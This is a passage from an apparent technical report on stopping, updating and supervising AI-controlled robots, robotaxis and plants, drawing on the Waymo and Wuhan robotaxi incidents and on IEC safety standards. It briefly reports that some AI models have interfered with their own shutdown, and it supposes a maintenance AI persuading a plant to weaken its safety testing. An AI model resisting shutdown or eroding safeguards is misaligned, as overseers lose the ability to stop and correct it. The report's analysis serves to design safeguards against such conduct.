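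In December 2025, a power cut affecting nearly a third of San Francisco led to a surge in requests for human confirmation from Waymo's self-driving cars. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that Saturday. They could treat these as four-way stops, but sometimes asked a person to confirm. The requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert quoted by Fortune (2025), called it an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed.

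Some robotaxis also blocked others. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet research at Stanford's law school, staff may need to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each one separately. Waymo's remedy includes giving the cars information about power cuts so they can proceed more decisively. The cars then send staff fewer requests, which shortens the queue, but this is safe only if the cars can handle dark junctions well enough on their own.

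Human supervision at Waymo's ratio is unrealistic for household devices, because the 4.4 million service robots that China produced in the first quarter of 2026 would need about 100,000 operators on duty at all times. Makers can use people for the few cases that automatic checks cannot resolve, but they need extra capacity in case a fault common to many devices produces thousands of cases at once.

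### Privacy and access to the evidence

Detection requires data from people's homes, and this data can cause harm if it is exposed. A log that shows what a robot did all day also shows when the family was out. Because DJI's servers received such data, one faulty permission check exposed thousands of homes. If a maker collects more data to detect intruders, an intruder who gets in can steal more.

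The device can do much of the checking itself. The robot can compare its camera images with its movements and send the maker only its software version, the number of overrides and a code for any failed test. A hundred bytes an hour is enough. Video can stay encrypted on the robot until the owner releases it after an accident. A hijacked robot might send a false summary, so the maker should use attestation to check the program that writes it, though attestation has limits.

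Minimal telemetry makes some faults harder to find. A maker can add random noise to each household's figures and still see that the fleet's average number of overrides has doubled. But noise that hides a family's habits also hides a single hijacked robot among thousands. The maker therefore needs accurate figures for a few security-related events, but not for household habits.

Privacy does not justify keeping all the evidence inside the company. Every company that Markey asked refused to reveal how often people intervene to help its cars, although a total contains no personal data. Carlucci and colleagues propose publishing aggregate figures, such as the time from alert to intervention, and giving full records to a designated auditor in confidence. They designed this for AI companies' security-sensitive details, but it would also suit household data. An auditor with access to DJI's server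 records could have checked the company's claim that it found no misuse, without publishing any floor plans. Each country's law determines whether a maker must report what its monitoring finds, but an auditor can check such a report only if the maker has kept the logs.

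## Stopping a device safely

Once a supervisor knows that a device is out of control, it should stop the device, but stopping takes time, and the device is still moving or carrying something until it finishes. The household robot with the soup, for example, has to put the pan down before it can switch off its motors. Designers therefore have to plan how the device will reach a safe state in a controlled way, as well as what that state is.

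### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop a machine. In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power at once. In category 1, the control system stops the machine under power and then removes the power. In category 2, it stops the machine and leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because a fault can restart a machine that still has power.

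The standard covers industrial machines, not cars or drones, but its categories are useful for comparing devices:

| Device | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Brakes lock the arm, but a magnetic gripper drops its load | The arm slows along its path, then the brakes lock | The motors hold the arm in position |
| Walking robot | It falls | It sits down, then switches off | It stands, which requires constant balancing |
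| Drone | It falls | It lands, then the rotors stop | It hovers until the battery runs low |
| Car in traffic | It rolls on without drive and perhaps without power steering | It pulls over, halts and shuts down | It halts with its systems on and can drive away |

Cutting the power is a safe way to stop only the robot arm, and not always. If the arm has pinned someone's hand to a table, the brakes that lock when the power is cut keep the hand trapped, so people nearby need a way to release the brakes. A drone that loses power at 50 metres hits the ground after √(2 × 50/9.81) ≈ 3.2 seconds at about 113 km/h, ignoring air resistance.

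Gentler stops require more of the device to be working. A car can pull over only if it can still steer and detect the kerb. Designers therefore need a ranked list of fallbacks, such as a parking space, then the hard shoulder, then the car's own lane with the hazard lights on. The car should choose the best one it can still reach.

### The watchdog

A stop command is useless if it never arrives. A watchdog deals with this by triggering a safe response when an expected signal fails to arrive. Suppose a remote operator's console sends a robot a short signal, or beat, every 100 milliseconds. Each beat resets a timer on the robot, which trips after three missed beats, and the robot then needs 0.5 seconds to halt. If the link breaks just after a beat, this happens:

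1. At 0 seconds, the last beat resets the timer.
2. At 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 seconds, no beat arrives, and the third miss trips the timer.
3. At 0.8 seconds, the robot is standing still.

If the link breaks just before a beat is due, the whole process takes about 0.7 seconds. At 1 m/s, the robot covers 0.30 metres before the timer trips and another 0.25 metres while braking steadily.

Waiting for three missed beats prevents many needless stops. The console sends 864,000 beats a day. If the link loses 1% of them at random, a timer that trips at the first miss would stop the robot more than 8,000 times a day. A timer that waits for three misses in a row would stop it about once a day. Waiting for five would reduce this to about once in thirty years, but would delay each stop by another 0.2 seconds. Real radio links lose beats in bursts, so either timer would stop the robot more often than this.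 Staff who are tired of restarting it may lengthen the timer without checking how much further the robot will travel before it stops.

A heartbeat shows only that whatever sends it is running. If a separate routine sends the heartbeats, they continue even when the main program has frozen. The main program should therefore send each heartbeat itself, and only after it has read its inputs and calculated a new command. Each heartbeat also needs a counter and a digital signature so that an intruder cannot replay old ones. Even then, a watchdog detects only missing heartbeats, so it will not stop a device whose AI has misread the scene but still sends them on time.

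### The path from the button to the motors

The stop command should not depend on the AI it is meant to stop. The AI's computer may have frozen, or an intruder may control it. In experiments, some AI models have also interfered with their own shutdown.

Training an AI to obey does not guarantee that it will stop. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, cites a proof that no finite penalty for disobedience is enough to ensure obedience. An AI that weighs penalties against rewards will ignore a stop command whenever the reward for continuing is large enough, so its designers would have to rank the command above every other goal. Perez concludes that if nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the AI, the safeguard has to be outside it.

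In a simple machine, the emergency button interrupts a circuit that supplies the motors. Current flows through the circuit all the time, so a cut wire has the same effect as pressing the button. For a category 1 stop, a small safety controller can signal the main computer to brake. Half a second later, the controller cuts the power, whether or not the computer has braked the machine. Cutting the power would make a walking robot fall, so the safety controller itself must be able to make the robot sit down.

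Stopping a device should not depend on a distant server. A stop button in an app typically sends its command from the phone to the maker's server and back to a robot in the same room, and it fails if any part of that route fails. An app button is useful when the owner is away, but the robot also needs a physical one. Releasing the physical button should not restart the robot, since a hand may still be under a wheel. Restarting should require a separate, deliberate command.

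### When the link fails

The right response to a lost link depends on what the link was for. A robot that a person is steering remotely should halt, because no one is controlling it any more. A robot holding a pan of soup can put it down using its own sensors. A heating controller should keep to its last schedule, because switching off in winter could freeze the pipes.

Stopping at once whenever the link fails also means that anyone with a radio jammer could halt every car in a street. If the cars carried on as normal, the jammer would block their owners' stop commands. A better rule is for the device to continue for a limited time, more slowly and with fewer functions, and then go to a safe state it can reach without help. Commands should also expire. Otherwise a robot that reconnects after an hour may carry out an order given when the kitchen was empty, even though someone is now in it.

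### Stalled robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan

Robotaxis have twice caused harm by stopping in large numbers. During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights while they waited for confirmation from a remote operator. Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing with California's utilities regulator. The first traffic lights failed at about noon, and the cars coped until about 5 p.m., when requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual number. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

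Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area, and the company logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people retrieved the remaining cars. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's figures, since 4% of 1,593 is 64. SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 were in the area, so it probably counted stops as cars. Waymo adds that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops.

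According to SFCTA, at least three of the cars hindered emergency services. An ambulance was 40 minutes late, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation where the power cut began. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January Waymo had told the regulator of only a "small number of instances". At a city hearing in March, the company declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

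After suspending the service, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. This was a much better way to stop, but it began almost an hour after the requests had surged. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests.

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped abruptly in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) puts the start at 8:57 p.m. A traffic police officer quoted in The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) said at least 100 cars were affected, while Carscoops (2026) gives around 200. Police reported no injuries, but other vehicles rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

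Passengers had very different experiences. One, quoted by the Chinese financial technology outlet 金融科技日报 (2026), saw a message promising that staff would arrive within five minutes. He or she waited ten, reached customer service through the SOS button, and got out. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes another passenger, whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. His car had stopped on an elevated ring road, and although the doors opened, passing traffic made it too dangerous to leave. A third needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service, according to Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026). After an hour in the car, he called the police, who found someone to drive the car to a safe place.

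The cause remains uncertain. Police suspected a "system failure", and by late July neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the details, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University quoted by Wang, thought that communication between the cars and Baidu's servers had probably broken down. A commentary by 数智研究社 (2026), *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, presents this as established and says that the cars stopped where they were when they lost the connection. Carscoops relays a different claim from an unnamed source, that Baidu's engineers had ordered the cars to stop and collect data. If so, the stop command worked as intended, and issuing it was the mistake. Zhu's explanation is more plausible because it fits the "network issue" that the company described to passengers.

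Baidu suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April. 凤凰网科技 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reported on 3 August that customers could order cars again in three districts. 金融科技日报 describes this as a limited restart on quieter suburban roads. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reports that the authorities also stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars across China in April. They resumed after a review that ended in late June. The partial restart in Wuhan took four months, whereas the service in San Francisco was largely back within a day.

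Whether a company should stop a faulty fleet at once depends on how dangerous the fault is. Suppose, for illustration, that a car halted in its lane has a 2% chance of being hit, and that a car needs ten minutes to find a parking space. Stopping 100 cars at once then causes two collisions on average. Letting them park first is safer unless the fault gives each car more than a 0.2% chance of crashing per minute, or about one crash every five minutes across the fleet. The real threshold is lower because a crash at full speed is worse than a bump from behind. But many faults, including a lost network connection, are far less dangerous than this, and a company can calculate such thresholds in advance.

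According to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), China's mandatory standard GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, specifies when such cars must begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre to reach a safe state and how they must carry it out. 数智研究社 reports that the draft submitted for approval required the car to use its own systems to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance.

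### How often nothing stops the system

Robotaxis at least came to a halt, but in roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases of AI harm that Perez analyzed, nobody and nothing stopped the system. He started with about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Two language models from different companies classified each case independently, under rules he had fixed in advance.

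This does not mean that stop buttons fail four times out of five, because the database contains many deepfakes, frauds and biased risk scores, which no button on a device could have stopped. It also collects cases in which AI caused harm, so a robot that someone stopped in time is unlikely to appear in it. For devices, the more useful cases are those in which a stop would have been possible but did not happen. In cases of false information and economic harm, somebody could usually have intervened but had no clear authority to do so. In cases involving vehicles, robots and autonomous agents, the technical means were mostly missing, and makers can supply those before sale.

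Perez argues that stopping a system requires, besides a switch, someone with the authority to use it and rules on what evidence justifies using it and whose knowledge counts. He compares four cases of increasing difficulty: an escalator, which anyone can stop; a chemical plant, which trained staff must shut down in the right order; a railway, where stopping one train affects the others; and AI agents, which may also resist being stopped. The robotaxis fit the railway case because stopping one affects others.

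Perez proposes a reform with two layers. The first would make it more likely that a dangerous system can be stopped. It includes a duty to maintain a means of stopping at every point where this is possible, a public emergency power over the underlying infrastructure, and access to evidence for regulators and independent evaluators. Because a stop will sometimes fail or come too late, the second layer provides backup channels and measures to contain and repair the harm. Perez wants both layers to account for the danger of stopping too much. He also finds that existing rules barely address when a system may start again. Of the forty laws and other instruments he surveyed, seven contain binding requirements to stop, and none fully covers coordination, preserving evidence and restarting.

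Escalators have a marked stop button that anyone present can press without permission, which is a good model for slow robots in public places. Pranksters would sometimes press it, but stopping a delivery robot on a pavement does little harm. The same button on the outside of a moving car would be dangerous.

Even a marked button is not enough by itself, because bystanders may not press it. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he died ten days later. A robot that has trapped someone should detect the resistance and release its grip without waiting for a bystander.

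### Remote kill switches

A remote kill switch lets the maker or an authority disable all affected devices over the network. This covers cases where a button on the device cannot help, such as a faulty update that reaches a million homes overnight or an AI worm that spreads while people sleep. The switch could also disable a stolen robot or an abandoned product that nobody will repair. Perez mentions a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the United States Congress in July 2026.

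The main objection to a kill switch is that whoever controls it can disable every device, including those that work properly. A faulty permission check once gave a stranger access to about 7,000 DJI vacuum cleaners. A similar fault that exposed a kill switch for hospital robots would be far more serious. Manufacturers can also misuse the switch. The maker of an iLife vacuum cleaner disabled it after the owner blocked its data collection.

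A lawful order can stop far more than intended. On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not restore the public one worldwide until 1 July. Any device that depended on the public model would have lost part of its AI for nearly three weeks, though nobody had found a fault in the device.

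A kill switch is also least reliable against the opponents people most want it for, because an intruder with complete control of a robot can block the command. Makers could instead let the device run only while it regularly receives fresh permission from a server, like a very slow watchdog timer. Blocking messages would then eventually stop the device, but a server failure would stop the whole fleet. Permission that lasts several days and covers only dangerous functions reduces this risk, but it also gives an intruder several days before those functions stop.

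Shared authorisation makes theft harder. Suppose three separate bodies, such as the maker, a regulator and an independent security centre, each hold a key, and devices obey only a command signed with two of them. If a thief has a 1% chance of stealing any given key in a year, independently of the others, the chance of stealing at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. The arrangement also works more reliably in an emergency. If each holder is reachable 95% of the time, at least two are reachable 99.3% of the time. Requiring all three keys would make theft rarer still, but would reduce this to 86%. The advantage disappears if all the keys are on the same company's servers, where one break-in could expose them together.

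A remote switch is no substitute for automatic braking, because the two people who must authorize it need minutes to agree. The switch should start each device's own procedure for reaching a safe state, never simply cut the power. It should stop devices in stages, by area, with a limit that the devices themselves enforce. If the command expires after a day unless the key holders renew it, a thief who uses it once cannot disable the devices permanently.

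People near a stopped device also need a local override. A firefighter must be able to move a disabled robot out of a doorway, and a family needs its heating in winter even if the maker has shut down the AI that runs it. But an unrestricted override would let the owner of an infected device put it back online. The override should therefore restore manual movement and basic functions while leaving the AI and the network connection switched off.

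## Updating, repairing and withdrawing devices after sale

After a supervisor stops a device, it needs a repair before it can safely start again. For intelligent terminals, the repair is often an over-the-air update, which changes the software or AI model over a network after sale. An update can also make a safe device dangerous. Suppose a laboratory tests a household robot and approves it. Six months later, the maker installs a model that recognises more objects but judges distances less accurately. The robot looks the same and carries the same label, but it no longer runs the model the laboratory tested. Changing the part of the AI that runs on the maker's server can have the same effect.

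A regulator could approve every update in advance, but this would delay urgent security fixes. A narrower check would cover only updates that can change what the device does, and China has introduced a review of agent upgrades. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve even the original version of a vehicle. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates when something goes wrong, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) explains.

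### How a secure update works

Moran (2021), in *IoT Firmware Update Architecture*, describes how a simple networked device should decide whether to accept an update. The Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* covers installation on phones. Together they give the following sequence:

1. **Release.** The programmers finish a new version but cannot send it out themselves. Whoever operates the devices decides whether to release it.
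2. **Signature.** The device receives a manifest, a small file that describes the update, and checks its digital signature with a key stored in the device. A valid signature means that an authorised signer approved the update and nobody has altered it since. The manifest also names the type of device, so that a lamp does not install software for a lock.
3. **Version check.** The device compares the update's number with that of its current software and refuses anything older.
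4. **Installation.** The device has two storage areas, or slots. While the old version runs from one, the device writes the new version into the other, reads it back and compares its hash with the expected value. A power cut at this point leaves the old version intact.
5. **Self-test.** The device restarts from the new slot and runs its checks. If they succeed, it marks the slot as good.
6. **Return.** If the new version repeatedly fails to start, the device goes back to the old slot by itself.

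The device then reports the result, so that the operator knows which devices still lack the update.

The version check is necessary because an old version keeps its valid signature after the maker has found a flaw in it. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* warns that an intruder with temporary access could install that version, use the flaw to take permanent control, and then switch off updates. Android therefore records the latest version number in storage that reveals tampering, and does not start any older version.

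This protection can conflict with the automatic return to the previous version. If the device raises the recorded version number before the new software passes its self-test, it will reject the old software when it tries to fall back. It should raise the number only after the new software has passed. If a fault appears a week later, the maker has to send the old software again under a new, higher number.

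A device can also pass its self-test and still not work properly. An Android phone marks its current version as good before an update even if the screen interface keeps crashing, because a phone that can still install software can still be repaired. That is sensible for a phone, but a robot's self-test should also cover the brakes, the stop button and the safety envelope, and check how the new model interprets a fixed set of scenes. The robot should run the test when it is idle and its gripper is empty.

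### How many devices should try an update first

No self-test covers everything, so makers release updates in stages, starting with a small part of the fleet. Suppose a fault strikes each device with probability *p* = 1/10,000 during the trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing at least one case among *n* devices is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For this to reach 95%,

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p* = 30,000.

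If an update causes a fault in one of every 10,000 devices, a trial on 1,000 devices has less than a 10% chance of revealing it. A trial on 30,000 devices would produce an average of three cases, compared with 100 if the maker updated a million devices at once.

A maker that sees an incident during a trial may not be able to tell whether the update caused it. Suppose robots already drop things at a rate that produces, on average, three incidents among 30,000 devices during a trial, and the update doubles that rate. The maker then expects six incidents, but the old version would produce six or more by chance in about 8% of such trials. To distinguish the two versions reliably, the maker needs a larger or longer trial.

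For a small fleet, distance is the better measure. Waymo's robotaxis were covering about 2 million miles a week in late 2025, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). By the same formula, a fault that occurs once in a million miles has a 95% chance of appearing within 3 million miles, which would take the whole fleet about ten days and a tenth of the fleet 15 weeks. For a fault that occurs once in 100 million miles, the whole fleet would need almost three years, and Waymo would have replaced the software many times by then.

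Even a trial on many devices will miss a fault if none of them meets the situation that triggers it. A trial in July, for example, will not show how a robot behaves around a lit Christmas tree. Zoox, another robotaxi company, recalled 105 vehicles in July 2026 after one of them drove into heavy smoke at a fire and got in the way of the emergency response. Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* reports that the company knew of no other such event. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, had told the industry that month that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". Fires are frequent across a city, even though a single car may seldom meet one. Makers should therefore test new software on such scenes, either staged on test tracks or replayed from recordings, before any customer receives it.

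Staged releases also miss faults that appear only when many devices interact. Suppose an update makes robotaxis ask a person for confirmation at every dark traffic light, and 3% of a fleet of 3,000 receives it. If each car made one request during a power cut and each request took a minute, those 90 cars would occupy Waymo's 70 or so operators for less than two minutes, but the full fleet would occupy them for about 43. Updating all the cars in one district first would at least show whether they block one another, which they would rarely do if they were scattered across a country.

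### The school bus recall

Waymo's robotaxis have a feature that keeps them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software version dated 20 August 2025 changed a different function, which predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, the software in some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing lights classified them as obstructing the bus, and they drove on, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The secure update procedure would not have prevented this, because the software was genuine and started correctly. A review limited to changes in the school bus rules would also have missed the problem.

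Waymo deployed the version widely in mid-September. On 22 September, its monitoring recorded the first event that the company later attributed to the fault, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus whose stop arm was still out. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Outsiders had also noticed the problem. An Atlanta television station broadcast a video in September, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives media reports as the agency's reason for opening an investigation on 17 October.

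On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. All 3,067 affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. The fleet had driven roughly 16 million miles in the meantime. Waymo decided on a formal recall only on 2 December, so the recall documented a completed repair. No collisions occurred, but in Austin a car drove past a bus while a pupil was still in the road.

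It was harder to establish whether the fix worked. The Austin school district had counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo assured it that updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. Some of those cars may not yet have had the final version. Atlanta's schools had reported six cases since May, so at least one may predate the August software, which would suggest a second cause.

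On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus but then passed it after a remote operator gave a wrong answer about the bus's signals. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, does not give a probable cause. But a fix to how the car ranks its priorities could not have corrected the operator's answer.

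In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo completed it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. This is weak evidence, since a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and few school buses run in summer. The formula that sets the size of a trial would give a better test. If the cars met 30,000 stopped buses in a row without passing one, the failure rate would very probably be below 1 in 10,000. For this test, Waymo would have to publish how many stopped buses its cars met, including those they handled correctly.

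Waymo had similar trouble with motorway construction zones. In spring 2026 it restricted motorway driving, and from 16 to 29 June it updated 3,871 cars, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It began to return cars to motorways on 25 June. In November, three of its cars entered an active closure near Burlingame, California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has since barred Waymo from motorways until it demonstrates an effective correction, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A fleet should regain a function only after someone has checked that the fix works, as the department now requires.

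An operator can restrict what a device does until a fix is ready. According to NHTSA, Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a remedy.

### Devices that updates do not reach

Waymo owns its cars and could update them all, but makers of household devices often stop sending updates while people are still using the product. *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (Kang, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that users expect such devices to last about ten years. If a maker supports a robot for five years from its launch, a family that buys one three years after the launch and keeps it for ten years will have updates for two years and none for the other eight. European law will limit this problem by requiring minimum support periods.

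Kang and colleagues cite a count of more than 2 million devices still in use after their makers ended support. Nearly 300,000 of them were still running five years after the companion app was abandoned. The team examined 61,500 Android apps for controlling such devices, all of which had either disappeared from Google's app store or gone two years without an update, and found security risks in 73.6% of them. In a sample check, however, a third of the apps that the team's software had selected did not control a device. A published flaw in a library is also not always exploitable in a particular app, and the share of apps with risks does not measure how many homes are affected.

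An abandoned app can become dangerous without anyone breaking into it. Kang and colleagues describe an app for smart plugs and locks that keeps sending data to its maker's web address. If the maker lets the address expire, a stranger can register it and obtain a valid certificate for it. The app would then send the stranger data showing when the family is out and whether the front door is locked. The stranger still could not install software on a device that checks signatures, because registering the address does not give them the signing key.

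Many cheap devices do not verify their software when they start. In a secure start-up, each program verifies the next before running it, beginning with a component in the hardware, so an update usually cannot add this protection to a device built without it. An intruder's software can survive indefinitely on an unprotected device and report that it has installed the latest update. If an owner has modified a device, the maker's update may fail to install or may erase the owner's changes. The owner who modified his iLife vacuum cleaner to work without the company's servers now has to find and fix its flaws himself.

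If no update is coming, somebody has to deal with the device in another way:

| Remedy | Who must act | Effect on attacks over the network | Effect on dangerous movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The owner | Ends them once the old device is off | Ends it |
| Isolation | The internet provider | Limits attacks on others, but not on devices in the same home | None |
| Recall | The maker, and often the owner | Ends them if the remedy works | Ends it if the remedy works |

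Replacement is the most reliable remedy, but a bankrupt maker will not pay for it, and owners may resell the old device. Kang and colleagues note that some makers offer a trade-in, while others only announce the end of support or do nothing. Isolation is the only one of the three remedies that doesn't need the maker or the owner to cooperate, so it is the best choice for hijacked television boxes, but it does not help with a robot that drives into people because its model estimates distances badly.

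A recall's effectiveness depends on how the repair reaches the device. In November 2026, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a recall of 220 Vanderhall off-road electric vehicles because their brakes could lock while the vehicle was in the air. According to CPSC's *Vanderhall Recalls Brawley GTS Electric Recreational Off Highway Vehicles (ROVs)*, owners had to stop driving and contact the company for instructions on installing new software through an app. The software had been available since 18 September. No AI was involved, but many household devices are repaired in a similar way. An owner who never hears of such a recall keeps driving with the fault, so a regulator should ask how many devices run the corrected version rather than how many notices the maker sent.

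### Who holds the signing key

Whoever holds the signing key can put new software on every device that trusts it. This gives the holder more power than a kill switch would, because new software can change what the devices do as well as stop them. The holder is usually the manufacturer, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Verified Boot*.

A thief with the maker's signing key could send a malicious update that passes every signature check. The thief could also give that update the highest possible version number, so that devices reject the maker's later repairs as outdated. Requiring two separately kept keys reduces this danger, as it does for a kill switch, and makers can keep a third key offline, used only to replace the others. If a company closes and its keys are lost, nobody can repair the devices that depend on them. If another company buys the keys, it gains control of devices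 in the homes of people who never chose to deal with it.

Locking a device therefore protects its owner from intruders but makes the owner dependent on the maker. The case for a lock is strong when the device can injure people. A criminal could talk an owner into installing harmful software, and an owner who removes a robot's speed limit endangers visitors as well. But the lock prevents useful repairs. Owners of Unitree's unrepaired robots, for example, could secure them properly only by hacking them. After the maker ends support, the lock may prevent repairs by the only people still willing to make them.

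A maker could let owners add their own key by pressing a switch inside the casing, which a stranger on the internet cannot do. The device would erase personal data first, so that a thief could not use the switch to read it, and would show each time it starts that it runs modified software. Remote attestation would report the change to any service that needs this information. The safety envelope would stay on its own locked chip, so the owner could replace the AI but not raise the speed limit. This would preserve the limits that protect bystanders, although a modified robot could still do harm at low speed.

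When support ends, the maker could send a final update that enables the switch on devices that lacked it. Publishing the signing key instead would be a mistake, because anyone could then sign software for every device still in use.

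## Supervising AI in factories and power systems

Factories, refineries and power stations ran dangerous processes automatically long before they used AI. Their engineers built one system to run the process and a separate one to prevent disaster. In a chemical plant, for example, the control system might keep a reactor at 180 °C by adjusting the flow of steam. The safety system, which has its own thermometer, computer and valve, shuts off the steam if the temperature reaches 200 °C. Run-time assurance gives a household robot similar protection, but industry also calculates how often the protection will fail.

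### Where AI enters a plant

Engineers use the term operational technology for computers that monitor or control physical equipment, and they often sort a plant's equipment into the levels of the Purdue model. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the American cybersecurity agency and partner agencies in six other countries, gives examples of AI at each level:

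| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors, valves | None of its own, but supplies data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Control-room systems for one process or line | Models that detect early signs of equipment faults |
| 3 | Systems for the whole site | Models that predict maintenance needs and advise operators |
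| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows or analyse plant data |

Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data copied out of the plant. Models at lower levels mostly predict a value or detect a deviation.

An AI that schedules production badly mostly costs money, but one that controls a robot arm can injure someone at once. An AI that tunes a process can also weaken the plant's protection without changing the safety system. Suppose the safety system acts when a reactor reaches 200 °C, and the AI speeds up production by running the reactor at 195 °C instead of 180 °C. The reactor will then reach 200 °C more often. If the safety system has to act once a year instead of once in ten years, and is equally likely to fail each time, accidents become ten times as frequent.

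### Integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. IEC 61508, the international standard for it, defines four safety integrity levels. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a presentation from an industry group, gives these values for protective systems that rarely have to act:

| Level | Average probability of failing when needed | Factor by which the system reduces the risk |
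|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

For protection that works constantly, such as a robot's speed limit, engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead. The standard also requires measures to prevent design errors, so a low failure probability alone is not enough to reach a level.

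### One shutdown channel or two

Suppose the reactor has one shutdown channel, made up of a thermometer, a computer and a valve. It fails dangerously and without anyone noticing at a rate of *λ* = 10⁻⁶ an hour, or about once in 114 years. A valve that has stuck open, for example, looks just like a valve that is open because all is well. Staff test the channel once a year, every *T* = 8,760 hours. On average a failure happens halfway between two tests and lasts for half a year, so the average probability that the channel doesn't work when the reactor overheats is

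*λT*/2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0044,

which is level 2. If a maintenance AI persuaded the plant to test the channel only every three years, the probability would rise to 0.013. The channel would drop to level 1 although nobody had changed any of its parts.

Now suppose the plant adds a second channel, and either one can shut off the steam. If the two failed independently, both would be broken at once with an average probability of (*λT*)²/3 ≈ 0.000026, which is level 4. But some failures hit both channels together. The same technician may calibrate both thermometers wrongly, or a flood may reach both computers. Let *β* be the share of failures with a common cause. The formula in IEC 61508, leaving out the short repair times, then becomes

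((1 − *β*)*λT*)²/3 + *βλT*/2.

With *β* = 10%, the first term is about 0.00002 and the second about 0.00044. The total is about 0.0005, which is level 3, and the shared cause accounts for about 95% of it. Two channels would reach level 4 only if *β* fell below about 1.7%.

Adding a third channel leaves the common-cause term in the simple formula unchanged. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using PDS method* describes a refined method that halves this term for three channels, assuming that some shared causes disable only two of them. The result is about 0.0002, which is still level 3.

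Engineers have to estimate *β*, and the estimate largely determines the result. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) treats 10% as a conservative value for two switches that cut a robot's power. The 61508 Association says engineers typically adopt the most conservative value without a proper evaluation. That practice may be reasonable for two switches, but 10% would be far too optimistic for two channels that run the same AI model.

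### Why the safety system must be separate from the AI

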